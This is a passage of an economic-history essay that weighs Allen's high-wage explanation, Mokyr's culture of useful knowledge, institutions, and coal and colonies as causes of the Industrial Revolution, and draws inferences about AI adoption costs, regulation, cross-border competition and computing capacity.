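The historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected thousands of records of what British hand spinners earned and produced, and concluded that spinning was badly paid and slow. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018) replies that most of these women worked part-time, as Allen's calculation had always assumed, and that many of the output records came from charities and spinning schools, whose spinners were slower than average. It also cites two sources on full-time work, costs from 1760 and an American government study of 1899. Both imply that a woman took about 1.1 days to spin a pound of cotton, close to Allen's figure of one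 day.

In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider respond with 1,500 more observations and a stronger objection. Merchants paid spinners by the pound, so a merchant who wanted cheaper yarn cared about the price per pound, not the hours the work took. They find that this price did not rise in a way that could explain the jenny. The disagreement depends partly on who bought the jennies. The value of a spinner's time matters if she bought the jenny herself, as Allen assumes, while the price per pound matters if a merchant bought it.

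Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda accept in *Precocious Albion* that British wages were high, but argue that British workers earned them by producing more, partly because they ate better. If a British worker cost twice as much as a French one and did twice the work, employers had no special reason to replace British labour. High wages would then be a result of the skill and good health that also made Britain inventive.

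Allen also shows that English workers lived better than most other workers. Wheat's share of English bread consumption rose from 20% in 1688 to 62.5% in 1764, and Englishmen were taller than men from southern and central Europe. But Kelly and colleagues could cite the same facts, since well-fed workers are usually more productive. Allen's case that British workers earned more is therefore much stronger than his case that British labour cost more for the same amount of yarn.

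Historians also doubt that most inventions of the period were meant to save labour. Christine MacLeod found that only 21% of patents had that purpose even at the end of the eighteenth century. Other inventions, such as gas lighting and the marine chronometer, were new or greatly improved products. Mokyr adds that firms try to cut all their costs, whichever input is expensive. Crafts defends Allen by arguing that patents are a poor guide, because small improvements to a labour-saving machine save labour even when the inventor doesn't state that purpose. He also finds some support for Allen in the economy as a whole, where wages stagnated while profits took a growing share of income, as one would expect from labour-saving technology.

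### When does scarce labour speed up invention?

Mokyr also objects that prices may influence which inventions people make without influencing how many. Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change treats these as separate questions. Inventors respond to prices, which favour saving an expensive input, and to market size, which favours inventions that work with a plentiful input. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace another.

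Scarce labour can raise or lower the rate of invention, depending on the type of technology. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) calls a technology strongly labour saving if it reduces the extra output that one more worker would add. Scarce labour speeds up the invention of such technologies and slows the invention of those that make an extra worker more useful. For example, it favours inventing a mechanical digger over a better spade, which sells best where there are many labourers to use it.

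In one of his examples, automation is a number between 0 and 1 that shifts weight from workers to machines, and it costs more to push it higher. The most profitable level is

automation = 1 − L^(1/3)

where L is the amount of labour employed. With L at 1/64, automation is 0.75 and the wage is 4. If a minimum wage of 5 reduces employment to 1/125, automation rises to 0.80. Total output can rise or fall, because better machines have to make up for the lost workers.

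In Kremer's model, a larger population speeds up invention, while in Allen's account expensive labour does. Acemoglu's condition helps to reconcile them, because both can be right about different technologies. The village equation at the start of this history is one of the Cobb–Douglas family, in which better techniques always make an extra worker more useful. Acemoglu proves that scarce labour discourages invention throughout that family. He finds that machines that take over workers' tasks tend to meet his condition for the opposite result. He adds that scarce labour may have encouraged invention in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries without doing so today, and that its effect can differ between industries.

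### How AI compares in price

Allen's work on the jenny does not discuss AI, so this is an inference from his theory. AI that takes over whole tasks is like the mechanical digger, and AI that helps people do their jobs is like the spade. High wages should therefore do more to speed up the invention of AI agents that work alone than of AI assistants, which sell best where there are many workers to assist.

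The gap between wages and machine costs looks large today. The jenny cost half a year's earnings in Britain and a year and a half's in France. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing power equal to a human brain costs 15,000 dollars, which is three months' earnings for someone who makes 60,000 dollars a year. For someone who makes 10,000, it is a year and a half's, as the jenny was in France. But a computer can work day and night, while the French spinner's jenny stood idle for most of the year. Most firms also rent AI by the task, so a small firm in a poor country doesn't have to buy a machine that it will seldom use.

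The size of the market favours AI more clearly. Almost any employer could use a general AI system, while only people who spun yarn had a use for the jenny. A leading model costs enormously more to develop than the jenny's £500, but the developer can spread that cost over customers in many countries. Britain's large home market helped make the jenny worth inventing, whereas an AI company in a small country can in principle sell to the whole world.

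Kelly and colleagues' objection applies here too. Pay is high in rich countries partly because workers there get more done, so employers should compare the price of AI with the cost of a finished task, such as a translated contract or a tested piece of software. An AI system that costs a tenth of an engineer's salary saves nothing if it does a twentieth of the engineer's work.

### A hypothetical calculation for AI

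The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a firm can install an AI system that triples what a clerk gets done in a day. Connecting it to the firm's records, testing it and training the clerk cost 60,000 dollars. The system costs 5,000 dollars a year to run and lasts five years. As in Allen's calculation, the investment has to return at least 15% a year. The third column assumes the firm handles the same amount of work with a third of the hours. The last column assumes, as Gragnolati and colleagues did for the jenny, that the firm keeps the same hours and sells three times as much at the same price.

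| Clerk's yearly pay, dollars | Yearly saving before running costs, dollars | Return with the same output, % a year | Return with three times the output, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 51 | 191 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 8 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 6,667 | loss | 8 |

If output stays constant, the system saves money where a clerk earns more than about 34,000 dollars. It would save money in the middle country if all its costs fell by 13%, and in the poorest if they fell by 71%. If costs fell 10% a year, that would take a little over one year in the middle country and about twelve in the poorest. If they fell 30% a year, it would take three and a half years in the poorest.

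Cheaper computing alone would not achieve this. If running costs fell by two-thirds a year and installation still cost 60,000 dollars, the system would pay in the middle country within a year. It would never pay in the poorest country, because five years of savings there come to only 33,000 dollars. Installation might cost less there, since local staff would do part of the work. Even so, how soon AI pays in poor countries may depend less on the price of computing than on the amount of work needed to fit it into a business.

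The last column shows how much the return depends on demand. A firm that can sell three times as much gains far more than one that can only cut hours, and in the middle country only the first firm's investment pays. But if every firm expanded this way, prices would probably fall, as yarn prices did, reducing the return.

### Where growth would rise first

On Allen's account, AI would raise growth first where wages are high and software can do the work. Automating highly paid computer work, such as programming, would save a lot of money and need no robots. Low-paid physical work would be automated late, as hand spinning was in low-wage countries, because the savings are small and the equipment is expensive. World output would accelerate gradually as automation became profitable in more occupations and countries.

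Ageing should move some countries earlier in that order. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more industrial robots, which they attribute to a shortage of middle-aged workers for manual factory jobs. As birth rates fall, labour is likely to become scarcer. But the finding about robots is only indirect evidence about software, which mostly competes with office staff.

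AI may also spread to poorer countries sooner than the spinning machines did. The jenny's successors took decades of improvement to become profitable outside Britain. If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, the cost of running a system of a given ability falls twelvefold in a little over two years. For work that needs almost no installation, a country with wages one-twelfth as high would then adopt AI only about two years later.

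Factor prices help explain where machines are profitable, but they explain less about how fast an economy grows afterwards. A lasting rise in growth would need continued improvement after machines were first adopted, and AI might change the prices that had encouraged their adoption. If AI did clerical work cheaply, clerks' wages could fall, and automating more of their work would save less money. People in jobs that AI could not do might become more expensive as everything else got cheaper, and those jobs would then be the most profitable to automate. If AI eventually did nearly all work, labour would no longer be the expensive input, and inventors would gain most from reducing the use of chips and electricity.

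## How far did growth depend on institutions and a culture of useful knowledge?

High wages could make a spinning machine worth having, but somebody still had to know how to build it, repair it and design a better one. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying what lasting growth requires, starts with the supply of such knowledge. He points out that earlier societies invented a great deal, but one invention rarely led to the next. Chinese craftsmen built sophisticated clocks in the eleventh century, but later generations lost the skill.

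### How knowledge came to build on itself

Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, and it includes a craftsman's experience as well as formal science. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, such as a recipe or the design of a pump. Every technique relies on some propositional knowledge, but often on very little. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, repeats Mokyr's example of James Lind, a naval doctor who showed in the mid-eighteenth century that citrus fruit prevents scurvy. Lind knew nothing of vitamin C, so he couldn't tell which other foods would work, or that boiling the juice would ruin it.

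Science and steam power advanced each other. Seventeenth-century experimenters discovered that the atmosphere has weight and that a vacuum can exist. Engineers used both facts to build engines in which air pressure pushed a piston into a vacuum. Nineteenth-century scientists who studied those engines worked out the laws of heat and energy, and Rudolf Diesel designed his engine from those laws. In Aventine's *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), Mokyr describes this as a feedback loop that may never settle into an equilibrium.

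For the loop to work, people who study nature and people who make things must learn from one another. Mokyr thinks ancient Rome lacked this exchange because its scholars looked down on manual work. He calls the change in eighteenth-century Europe the Industrial Enlightenment, a movement to apply systematic inquiry to practical problems and make the results easy to find. His prime example is the engineer John Smeaton, who built small waterwheels and measured which design worked best without worrying about why. James Dowey later counted the libraries, learned societies and mechanics' institutes in each English county, and found more invention where there were more of them. That fits Mokyr's theory, although inventive towns were probably also more likely to found libraries.

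Mokyr argues that Europe grew because it was politically divided but intellectually connected. Thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another country, and scholars across the continent read and criticised one another's work. France and the Netherlands had an Enlightenment too, so Mokyr explains Britain's lead by the skill of its craftsmen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), he traces that skill to apprenticeship. Guilds controlled training in most of continental Europe, while a young Englishman could choose his master, so masters had to compete. Mokyr argues that inventors achieve little without people who can install, operate and maintain their machines.

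### Testing the theory on inventors and counties

Robert Allen, whose own theory rests on wages and energy prices, tested the Enlightenment explanation on 79 inventors. About half had some link to Enlightenment science. These links were common among steam engine builders but rare in textiles and metals, which mattered much more to the economy. Merchants, lawyers and capitalists made up 4.6% of the population but 32.8% of the inventors. Many other inventors were artisans' sons. Nearly all the inventors experimented, which Allen considers an old habit that better education had spread.

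Crafts considers this a partial test at best. Mokyr attributes most of the productivity gains to small improvements by craftsmen whose names nobody recorded, so a list of famous inventors leaves them out. But their anonymity also makes his claim hard to test. Crafts adds that practical knowledge may have spread through factories and growing towns instead of books and scientific societies.

Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr partly filled this gap in 2012 with a sample of 759 British mechanics and engineers. Most had learned through apprenticeship, and formal education played a minor role. Many published their work and joined in public debates. More than 40% never took out a patent, so patents can't have been the main incentive for them. Meisenzahl and Mokyr found different patterns in textiles and warned against generalising from that industry. But Allen's objection is strongest in textiles, where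 the historian Donald Cardwell remarked that nothing in the new machines would have puzzled Archimedes.

Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew fastest in counties that began with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, while literacy and banks explained little. The link between low wages and growth is a problem for Allen's theory, though his theory compares countries. The result supports Mokyr's account of craftsmen more than his account of the Enlightenment, because the same pattern would appear if clockmakers and smiths had acquired their skills without any contact with science. According to Nuvolari, Mokyr puts more emphasis on mechanical skill in his recent work but still believes that a scientific outlook shaped it.

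### Did limited government make the difference?

The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast looked for the origins of growth in England's constitution. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), they argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made property safer by making the monarch dependent on Parliament. Earlier kings had forced subjects to lend them money, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who ruled against them. Once Parliament controlled taxes and the courts were independent, lenders could trust the state to repay them. Government debt rose from £1–2 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast thought private investors gained the same security.

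Two studies of interest rates count against this view. Gregory Clark found that the returns English investors earned on land and other private assets between 1540 and 1800 did not change around 1688. If the risk of losing property had been holding back private investment, those returns should have fallen once the risk was gone. Clark concluded that property had been secure since at least 1600. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688, and that wars explained much of the movement. Parliament may still have helped the state to borrow far more than before.

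The dates are also a problem. Productivity growth did not speed up noticeably until more than a century after 1688.

Parliament may have helped growth more by changing property rights than by protecting them. Landowners who wanted to enclose common fields or build a canal could ask Parliament for an act that overrode older claims. Crafts cites Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson's count of such acts, which rose from about 25 a year in the 1720s to 175 a year in the 1820s. He finds Mokyr's view of Parliament as an agent of reform more convincing than North and Weingast's argument.

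Other measures of institutional quality improved too late to explain the start of the industrial revolution. The share of money that people held in forms other than cash, which indicates trust in contracts, rose from 26% in 1790 to 76% in 1870. Fortunes made from government favours were still prominent until about 1839. Britain therefore industrialised while its institutions were still quite corrupt, and growth may have improved institutions as much as the reverse.

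### Who blocked new machines?

Institutions can also matter by giving people the power to block technology that would harm them. Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson modelled this in 2006. In their model, new technology gives a ruler more to tax, but it also creates wealthy rivals and may weaken the ruler's hold on power. Rulers who face strong political competition don't block it, because they would lose office by falling behind. Secure rulers don't block it either, because it is unlikely to threaten their position. The rulers who block it are those in between, who have few rivals but could still lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Russia and Austria-Hungary, whose rulers feared that railways and factories would undermine the old order.

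Producers can block technology too. In 1999, Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott modelled an economy in which groups of workers or firms hold a monopoly on the existing way of working and can keep out better methods. In the model, removing those monopolies roughly tripled output without any extra inputs. That is a large gain, but it raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

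Workers who lost out to machines sometimes destroyed them. Luddites smashed textile machinery in the Midlands and northern England from 1811, and the government made machine breaking punishable by death and sent about 12,000 troops against them. Mokyr considers this response exceptional, because governments elsewhere in Europe tended to compromise with protesters. He thinks it may have helped start and sustain the industrial revolution. In France, crowds around Rouen destroyed hundreds of spinning machines in 1789. The historian Jeff Horn argues that fear of workers made French manufacturers and officials cautious about mechanising for years afterwards.

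Machine breakers sometimes succeeded in Britain. Farm labourers attacked threshing machines across southern and eastern England in the Swing riots of 1830. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that parishes with threshing machines were more likely to riot. The government transported hundreds of rioters to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Resistance therefore delayed one technology in one industry, even though the government was willing to use force.

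Mokyr's claim about repression rests on comparing a handful of countries that also differed in wages, skills and much else. Britain would plausibly have industrialised more slowly if its government had given way to the Luddites, but this evidence can't show how much more slowly.

### What would AI need permission to do?

None of these theories was about AI, so what follows is an inference from them. Automated research could supply ideas very quickly, but those ideas raise output only if people are free to test them, use them and compete with established firms. Three current examples suggest that a country could allow one of these and forbid another.

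The European Union's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. It will impose duties such as record-keeping and human oversight on systems used for purposes like hiring and credit scoring. The law therefore leaves AI research much freer than AI use. But many ideas need testing in the physical world, where older rules apply. Even if an AI system designed a thousand promising drugs in a week, regulators would still require human trials, which usually take years.

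American dockworkers have limited the use of new machines by contract, without needing to break them. After a three-day strike in 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents workers at ports from Maine to Texas, won a six-year agreement that bars fully automated terminals. This resembles Parente and Prescott's model, in which a group that controls the existing way of working decides whether a better one can enter. The agreement applies only to ports and expires in 2030, so it delays full automation there but does not permanently ban it.

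Established AI companies also have an interest in limiting competition. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use forbade customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Such terms protect a company's investment in research and may encourage it to invest more. They could also make it harder for a newcomer to displace the company, especially if AI systems became the main tool for building other AI systems.

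Rules on using AI and rules on researching it would affect growth differently. If a rule delays the use of each new idea by five years, the economy eventually grows as fast as it would have without the rule, but stays five years behind. A rule that permanently slowed research would reduce the growth rate. Most regulation of particular industries delays use. But if AI systems needed new factories, power stations and robots before they could do more research, delays in building them would slow research too.

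### What historians and institutional economists say about AI

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) called AI a fabulous research assistant and cited a Google DeepMind system that had identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. His theory suggests that AI could strengthen the loop between science and engineering by helping scientists explain nature and engineers use the explanations.

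But he does not predict explosive growth. He told Aventine in November 2025 that AI was "not going to create abundance". He hoped it would offset climate change, government debt and ageing populations, and said he would be quite happy if it kept society from deteriorating. He also said it would be rash to predict AI's effects so early, just as the inventor of an early steam engine could not have foreseen what steam would do.

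Mokyr disagrees with economists who think that growth must slow because ideas are getting harder to find. He accepts that trade, investment and better institutions all bring diminishing returns, but he argues that science also creates tools that put new discoveries within reach. X-ray crystallography, for example, helped to reveal the structure of DNA and led to more than 20 Nobel prizes. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, a business school's summary of a speech he gave in Shanghai, also includes evidence for the pessimists, such as the cost of developing a new drug, which has doubled about every nine years since 1950. Mokyr's argument is a reason why the return to research, r, might rise in the condition r + d > 1, but he doesn't estimate by how much. The measured decline in research productivity already includes the help from lasers and computers, so AI would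 have to help researchers more than those tools did.

Institutions worry him more than technology. In his lecture he named four conditions for innovation:

- rewards for talented people, and no punishment for challenging accepted views
- an open market for ideas that nobody dominates
- freedom for creative people to move
- a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent

He thinks populism, hostility to immigrants, trade barriers and misinformation now threaten these conditions. Institutions have usually adapted to new technology, but slowly, and he compares a sudden acceleration to the environmental shocks that cause mass extinctions. He told Marketplace (2025) that if technology improves and institutions don't, more power goes to people who are likely to abuse it. In his published lecture, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), he says there is no guarantee that institutions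 will respond in time. In November 2026 he told Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Capitalisn’t* that investment in AI looked like a bubble, but he still wanted to move faster because climate change and ageing are urgent.

If Mokyr is right about how slowly institutions adapt, they would struggle to keep up with growth of 30% a year. If a law took ten years to pass, the economy would be almost 14 times larger by then than when the law was drafted.

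Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with Robinson for work on institutions, focus more on who gains. Their *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) compares AI with the early industrial revolution, when cotton became one of Britain's largest industries but weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. They argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks or enough hiring elsewhere, and that workers need the power to claim a share of the gains. In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem* (Wong, July 2026), Johnson said that AI would by default replace many people in routine jobs, including early-career office workers.

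Acemoglu also doubts that AI companies are building the right thing. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints his suggestion that they may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He takes intelligence to be general-purpose and usually well adapted to its environment, and he thinks the AI debate wrongly equates it with pursuing goals independently. He accepts that current models have impressive abilities. His argument is mainly about the direction of technology and doesn't set a limit on how fast output could grow.

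Politics links the two concerns. If AI replaces many workers and gives them little in return, more people will have a reason to resist it, and unlike the Luddites, most of them can vote. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the Chicago Booth Review podcast that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions stop new ideas from changing society. According to Partridge (2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*), he also thinks new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity.

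Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to choose stories with reassuring endings. Mokyr may be open to this criticism when he says that AI will not cause lasting unemployment because earlier machines did not. He expects a shortage of workers instead, as populations age.

### Does competition between countries defeat blocking?

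Opponents of a technology can delay it at home, but they can't stop foreigners from using it. On this argument, a country that blocks AI will fall behind and eventually allow it, so blocking affects where growth happens more than whether it happens. Mokyr similarly expects cuts to American science funding to move innovation to China, Europe or elsewhere, with perhaps a small slowdown during the move.

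Britain's attempts to keep its technology to itself are good evidence that knowledge is hard to contain. Parliament banned skilled artisans from emigrating from 1718 to 1824. It also banned exports of textile machinery from 1774 and lifted the last restrictions in 1843. Neither law worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. William Cockerill took British methods to Belgium, where his family became leading machine makers. The historian David Landes estimated that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were in continental Europe by 1825.

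But these were bans on exporting technology, not on using it at home. Their failure shows that a leading country struggles to keep a monopoly, but not that every country will adopt what it can copy. French manufacturers had access to the spinning jenny from 1771 but made little use of it. Russia's rulers allowed very few railways until 1856, a quarter of a century after the first railway between two British cities opened. Competition overcame their resistance only when they lost the Crimean War.

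Faster growth would make such delays much more costly. Suppose a country's rules keep it a fixed number of years behind the leading economy, but it otherwise grows just as fast. The table shows how much poorer it would be than the leader.

| Years behind | Leader grows 2% a year | Leader grows 10% a year | Leader grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 38% | 73% |
| 10 | 18% | 61% | 93% |
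| 20 | 33% | 85% | 99.5% |

Voters might accept being 18% poorer to protect familiar jobs, but very few would accept being 93% poorer. Governments would also worry about falling behind militarily. Explosive growth in one large country would therefore put heavy pressure on the others to allow it. But that pressure would build only after the gap had opened, so it wouldn't ensure that any country went first.

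Foreign competition has less effect on work that has to happen locally. If American ports automate slowly, cargo for New York can't land in Shanghai instead. The same applies to much of health care, construction and education. Foreign success could persuade voters to change the rules, but foreign companies couldn't simply take customers the way Lancashire's mills took them from hand spinners in India.

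AI software can also spread more easily than cotton machinery did. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them across a border in minutes, whereas Slater had to carry the designs in his head. Chips are much harder to copy, and harder to replace than anything Britain restricted. A few factories make the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Those controls are also evaded, but a country that can't make or buy enough chips can't run a large AI workforce even if it has the software.

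The number of competing states also matters. When the historian Edward Gibbon praised Europe's rivalries in the 1780s, he counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and many smaller states. An inventor rejected by one ruler could try another. Only a few countries can now train leading AI models, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. An agreement between those two governments could slow AI research more than any agreement among Gibbon's states could have slowed the steam engine, though rivalry makes such an agreement difficult to reach. Mokyr calls competition between nations a "knife-edge problem" because the rivalry that encourages science can also lead to war, as it did in 1914.

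## How much did coal, colonies and location matter?

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argued that Britain pulled ahead after 1750 because it had coal close to its industry and farmland across the Atlantic. He thinks institutions and culture explain little of Britain's lead, because in 1750 the richest parts of China had markets about as free as Europe's and living standards about as high.

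### Two rich regions short of land

Pomeranz compares England with the Yangzi Delta, the region around present-day Shanghai. Farm labourers in the delta spent about 55% of their earnings on grain in the seventeenth century, and the English rural poor spent about 53% on basic food in the 1790s. Cloth output per person in the delta in 1750 was close to England's in 1800. Both regions were also running short of food, fuel, fibre and timber from the land. Forest covered only about 5% of Britain by 1800.

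The delta had long traded cloth for rice, timber and raw cotton from the rest of China. That trade shrank as the population of the supplying regions grew and people there ate more of their own rice and wove more of their own cloth. Pomeranz estimates that a woman in the delta who spun and wove could buy 22% to 42% less rice with her earnings in 1800 than in 1750.

Britain escaped this squeeze partly through coal. Its seams lay fairly near London, which had customers and skilled craftsmen. Its mines also flooded, so owners needed pumps. Coal at the pithead was so cheap that even very wasteful steam engines were worth running there, which gave engineers a reason to keep improving them. China's largest deposits lay several hundred miles inland from the delta, and miners there mainly needed ventilation.

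The Americas supplied much of the rest. Enslaved workers grew sugar and cotton for export, and the plantations had to keep exporting to pay for more captives, food and cheap cloth. Free farmers might instead have started weaving their own cloth, as people in inland China did. Pomeranz thinks Britain might otherwise have resembled Denmark rather than starved. Denmark farmed its land ever more intensively and prospered with little industry until after 1850.

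The claim of equal living standards is open to dispute. Allen's wage figures put the living standards of labourers in most of Asia far below those of labourers in north-western Europe. Pomeranz looks at household consumption instead. Hired labourers were among the poorest people in the delta, so their wages may understate how well most families lived, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *England's Divergence from China's Yangzi Delta* (Brenner and Isett 2002) emphasises property relations. English tenants had to farm for profit to keep their leases, while peasants in the delta held their plots securely enough to put feeding their families first. If this is right, the two regions were on different paths before coal mattered.

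### Why an economy of plants and muscle has a ceiling

The historian E. A. Wrigley made a more general argument about land. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants. They fed the people and animals that did the work, and wood supplied the heat for cooking, brewing and smelting. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley explains that plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, so the area of land limited how much a country could make or transport.

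Food limited work especially sharply, as Wrigley shows in *The Path to Sustained Growth*. A man needs about 1,500 kilocalories a day to stay alive. If he eats 3,500, he has 2,000 left for work, and if he eats 2,500, he has 1,000. Cutting his food by less than a third therefore halves the work he can do.

Growth in such an economy tended to undo itself, as in the Malthusian village, and Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded that it must eventually stop. Coal removed the limit because it is a stock of energy built up over millions of years and does not depend on each year's harvest. On Wrigley's figures, the energy that England and Wales obtained from food, fodder, wood, wind and water rose 2.5-fold between the 1560s and the 1850s, while England's population rose 5.5-fold. Energy from coal rose more than 240-fold. At first coal supplied only heat, but steam engines turned heat into motion,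 so coal could replace muscle as well.

Coal use per person doubled about every fifty years throughout those three centuries, so coal alone doesn't explain why growth rose after 1750 and not after 1650. Wrigley treats coal as necessary for the industrial revolution but not sufficient.

### How much land did coal and colonies replace?

Historians measure this relief in "ghost acres", the extra land Britain would have needed to grow a substitute. For coal, that means the woodland needed to supply the same heat every year without shrinking. For American cotton, Pomeranz counted the pasture needed to produce enough wool to replace it. For comparison, Great Britain covers about 57 million acres.

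| What relieved the shortage | Date | Ghost acres, millions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | early 1800s | 15 | Wrigley |
| Coal | early 1800s | 21 | Pomeranz |
| American cotton | 1830 | 23 | Pomeranz |
| Caribbean sugar | 1831 | 1.2–1.6 | Pomeranz |
| Coal | about 1832 | 90–127 | Theodoridis and colleagues |

By Pomeranz's figures, cotton was at least as important as coal. Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018), in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*, found that Pomeranz had compared coal in 1815 with cotton in 1830, by which time coal use had nearly doubled. He had also assumed that an acre of woodland yields 1.45 tons of dry wood a year, when a realistic British figure is about 0.85. With matching dates and lower yields, coal replaced three to five times as much land as cotton, sugar and timber together.

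Theodoridis and colleagues also counted the land that went into Britain's exports. In 1832 Britain's imports still took more land to produce than its exports, mainly because of potash, an alkali that North American settlers made from the ash of cleared forests and British firms used to bleach cloth and make glass. By 1849 Britain was a net exporter of land, if the coal used to make its exported iron and cloth is counted as the woodland needed to supply the same heat.

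These sums make colonies look less important than coal, although they count only land, not forced labour. They also don't measure how much slower growth would have been, because without coal people would have lived in colder houses, made less iron and looked for other fuels rather than plant 100 million acres of trees.

### Did cities near coalfields grow faster?

*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) compares European cities near coalfields with cities farther away, before and after coal-using technology spread. Its data cover 2,180 cities between 1300 and 1900, according to the Economics Observatory. Before 1750, distance from coal made no difference to growth, but afterwards cities closer to coal grew substantially faster. The journal version (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) has the same result.

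People may have searched hardest for coal near cities that were already growing, which would make coal look more important to their growth than it was. But Fernihough and O'Rourke still found that coal had an effect on city growth when they used distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and formed long before any city existed. They attribute about 60% of the growth in European city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal, after allowing for trends within each country.

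This is strong evidence that coal affected where industry grew, but weaker evidence that it raised total growth. If a family of four moves from a city without coal to a city with it, the gap between the cities' populations changes by eight, but Europe's population stays the same. City size is also only a rough guide to income, for which no comparable local data exist.

### Could Britain have managed without coal?

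Gregory Clark and David Jacks imagined a Europe with no coal, in which Britain bought Baltic timber at about twice the cost. They estimated the loss at no more than 4% of national output even in the 1860s, because fuel was a small part of the economy's costs. The Economics Observatory calls these findings admittedly speculative. Clark and Jacks concede that Baltic forests would have been under strain by the 1860s, but they think the textile revolution would have been well under way before energy became a serious constraint.

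Mokyr used similar reasoning about Ireland, which imported British coal at 2 to 2.5 times the British price. Outside metalworking, fuel made up at most 4% of Irish costs, and lower wages should have more than offset the higher price of coal. Mokyr also points out that water power could replace coal, but good rivers were scarce in some places. *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British “Cottonopolis”* describes steam engines that pumped water back up to turn a mill's waterwheel again. Of the 64 such engines known from cotton mills, 24 stood in the river basin around Manchester.

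Pezzey, Stern and Lu (2017), in *Directed Technical Change and the British Industrial Revolution*, object that calculations like Clark and Jacks's leave out the effect of scarce fuel on invention. In their model, one industry uses wood and another uses coal:

Y = [γ · W^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, W and C are the outputs of the wood-using and coal-using industries, and γ is the weight on wood-using goods. The parameter σ measures how easily buyers switch between the two kinds of goods. The quantity of wood is fixed, while firms can buy any amount of coal at a constant price. If σ is above 1, inventors concentrate on machines for the more plentiful fuel, because those machines have a larger market.

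If the country is thinly populated and has plenty of wood, inventors improve wood-using machines, coal becomes even less attractive, and the economy can stay close to stagnation for ever. If the population grows, there is less wood for each worker, invention gradually turns to coal, and growth accelerates. With British data for 1560 to 1900, the model produces a plausible history in which cheap coal is necessary for the industrial revolution. But the model assumes that goods made with wood and goods made with coal are easy to substitute for each other, and the evidence for that comes from Sweden in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

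How much coal mattered depends mainly on how much inventors would have achieved without cheap coal. Fuel's share of costs doesn't show this, because a cheap input may lead to machines that nobody would otherwise have built. The early steam engine, for example, was at first worth running almost nowhere except at a coal mine.

### Where the computing power is

Pomeranz and Wrigley wrote about coal, so applying their arguments to AI is an inference. AI needs chips, electricity and sites for data centres, and a few countries have most of them. The United States had about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI in May 2025, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. The database behind this estimate covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true share could be quite different. Chinese developers have trained almost all their models on American hardware,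 and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips.

AI use is much less concentrated. The United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity.

Electricity also limits how fast capacity can grow in rich countries. Data centres used about 4% of American electricity in 2023, and the White House report cites forecasts of 7% to 12% by 2028. At the upper forecast, their share would triple in five years. Two more triplings would take it to 108% by 2038, so growth at that pace would require a great many new power stations.

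Components are scarce too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that prices had climbed for data centre inputs such as memory chips. The White House report also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need more than 10% of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. Companies building data centres in Northern Virginia face long waits for a grid connection. By April 2025 the US Department of Energy had identified 16 sites where existing energy infrastructure would allow quick construction. Sites with spare power therefore attract data centres somewhat as coalfields once attracted industry.

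### Is a second Great Divergence coming?

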